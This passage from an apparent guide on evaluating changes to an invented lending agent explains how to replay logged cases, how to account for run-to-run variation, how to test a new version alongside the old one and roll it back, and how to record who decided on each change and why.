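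Suppose the invented agent misreads a particular payslip in one run out of five. A single replay would look fine 80% of the time, while ten replays would include at least one misreading 89% of the time. Even ten correct readings out of ten are compatible with a misreading rate of up to about 26%. The developer should therefore record how many runs were correct rather than marking the payslip only as passed or failed.

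Replaying 2,000 applications ten times through both versions would take 40,000 runs. Replaying them all once, then repeating only the cases that changed and a random sample of those that didn't, would take fewer. The developer should also run the frozen version twice to see how often its results vary. If five incomes differ between two runs of the same version, five differences in a new version are weak evidence that the change had an effect.

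Small tests need to be repeated more times than large ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) averages accuracy over as many as 64 runs for a set of 30 competition problems, but over only four runs for a set of 500 mathematics problems.

A lender that runs its own model can remove much of the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software whose results don't depend on the batch. It slows the model by about 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for an earlier version from Thinking Machines Lab. That slowdown is acceptable for a test. But a repeatable result isn't necessarily reliable, because the model could still misread the payslip after a tiny change in layout, and rerunning the original wouldn't reveal this.

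Huo and colleagues point to metamorphic testing, which checks how outputs should relate when an input changes. If a tester changes "fortnight" to "month" on the invented payslip, the recorded income should fall from 3,250 to 1,500 euros, but the income should stay the same if the tester changes only the applicant's name. Such tests also suit the agent's letters, because the tester can check that each letter gives the recorded income, however it is worded.

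### When the agent leaves the recorded path

Recorded tool responses are useful only while the new version makes the same calls. If the old agent searched a database for active customers and the new one searches for active and pending customers, the recorded response will leave out the pending ones. Replay software should therefore match a response to the tool's name and arguments and stop if it finds no match, because returning the next recorded response regardless could make a bad version look good.

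Suppose a new version of the invented agent asks applicants for a second payslip when the pay dates look odd. The log contains no reply, because the old version never asked. The developer could supply a made-up payslip or have a language model play the applicant, but both would test the agent against a guess about what applicants do.

The log also can't show what would have happened after a different decision. If the new version approves an applicant whom the old one refused, the developer can check the income against the payslip, but nobody knows whether that person would have repaid the loan, because repayment records exist only for people who received loans. A replay is therefore a much better test of whether the agent reads incomes correctly than of whether the lender should lower its pass mark.

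Research on robots shows that simulated tests can go wrong in many ways. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) describes a typical repair, in which an agent corrects a robot's grasping program and reruns it from fifty starting positions in a simulator. Software must then judge whether each attempt succeeded. In one benchmark the paper cites, the best of 13 automatic judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. In another analysis, about a quarter of the failed runs involved a success condition that the instruction had left out or contradicted. A lender that uses a language model to grade its agent's letters should also have people grade some of them, and count how often the grades differ.

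### Trying the change on live work

Huo and colleagues recommend running the whole process in a copy of the live system before a change reaches real customers. They recommend checking files, database records and calls to outside services as well as the final answer. The new version usually then gets a small share of real cases. For a chat service with 10 million conversations a day, a 1% share would provide 100,000 test conversations in a day.

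Testing a new version on a small share of applications works badly for a small lender. If the invented lender receives 2,000 applications a year and gives the new version 5% of them, that version will process about six fortnightly payslips a year, and one monthly payslip with a badly timed bonus about every two years. The lender would learn faster by running both versions on every application and using only the present version's results. An officer could then read the cases where the results differ. Until the test is over, fortnightly payslips should keep going to an officer, as request 31 provides.

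The lender should decide in advance what would make it stop, for example a recorded income far above the salary in the employer's letter. It should also test switching back to the old version before it needs to. Switching back would restore the original fault, so the officers would have to resume reading fortnightly payslips at the same time.

Switching back changes only future decisions. The lender can't easily take back a loan it has paid out, and it would have to contact people whom the withdrawn version wrongly refused. It could find them by the version number in each trace.

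### Who decides, and what to record

The person who proposes a change should not be the only one to approve it. At the invented lender, a developer could run the tests, a loan officer could judge the changed cases, and the manager responsible for lending could decide. If the provider has to make the change, the lender should still test it on its own log, because the provider may never have seen a fortnightly payslip. Instructions that agents write for themselves from past runs need the same check. Huo and colleagues warn that such instructions can be wrong or contradict each other, and they leave open who should audit them.

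When proposals conflict, the developer can replay the same cases through each:

| Invented replay | Request 34: pay dates | Request 31: pay period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread incomes corrected | 114 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Correct incomes made wrong | 9 | 0 |
| Monthly payslips sent to an officer because they state no period | 0 | 40 |
| Extra work at five minutes each | none | 3 hours 20 minutes |

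Request 31 is clearly better here, since it avoids 15 wrong incomes for less than half a day's work. Other conflicts depend on what the lender wants. If one officer proposes treating unstated pay as monthly and another proposes asking the applicant, a replay can show how many people each change would affect, but the manager should decide openly how much delay is acceptable to avoid a mistake, and give a reason. Teso and colleagues note that systems with editable rules need some way to resolve such conflicts. Without one, the outcome may depend on whose edit the software applies last.

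The decision then goes into the log:

```
DECISION ON CHANGE REQUEST 34   (invented)

Proposal      Multiply pay by 26/12 if the last two pay dates
              are within 16 days. From operator 3.
Test          2,000 logged cases, compared with agent 2.4
              114 corrected, 6 still wrong, 9 newly wrong
Decision      Not adopted. Request 31 adopted in agent 2.5.
Reason        Overstates income for monthly earners with a bonus
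Decided by    Lending manager. Developer 7 ran the test.
Go back if    A monthly income changes (applies to agent 2.5)
Reply sent    "Your rule corrected 114 payslips, but it more than
              doubled the income of nine people with a bonus. We
              will show pay dates to officers when a payslip
              states no period."
```

An auditor who reads a refusal next year will need to know which rules applied when it was issued, and why. Without a record of the reason, a new developer might propose the same pay-date rule again, or remove a check whose purpose nobody remembers. The reply matters because people who never hear what happened to their reports may stop sending them. It also lets the proposer correct the lender, for example by pointing out that the test included no weekly payslips.
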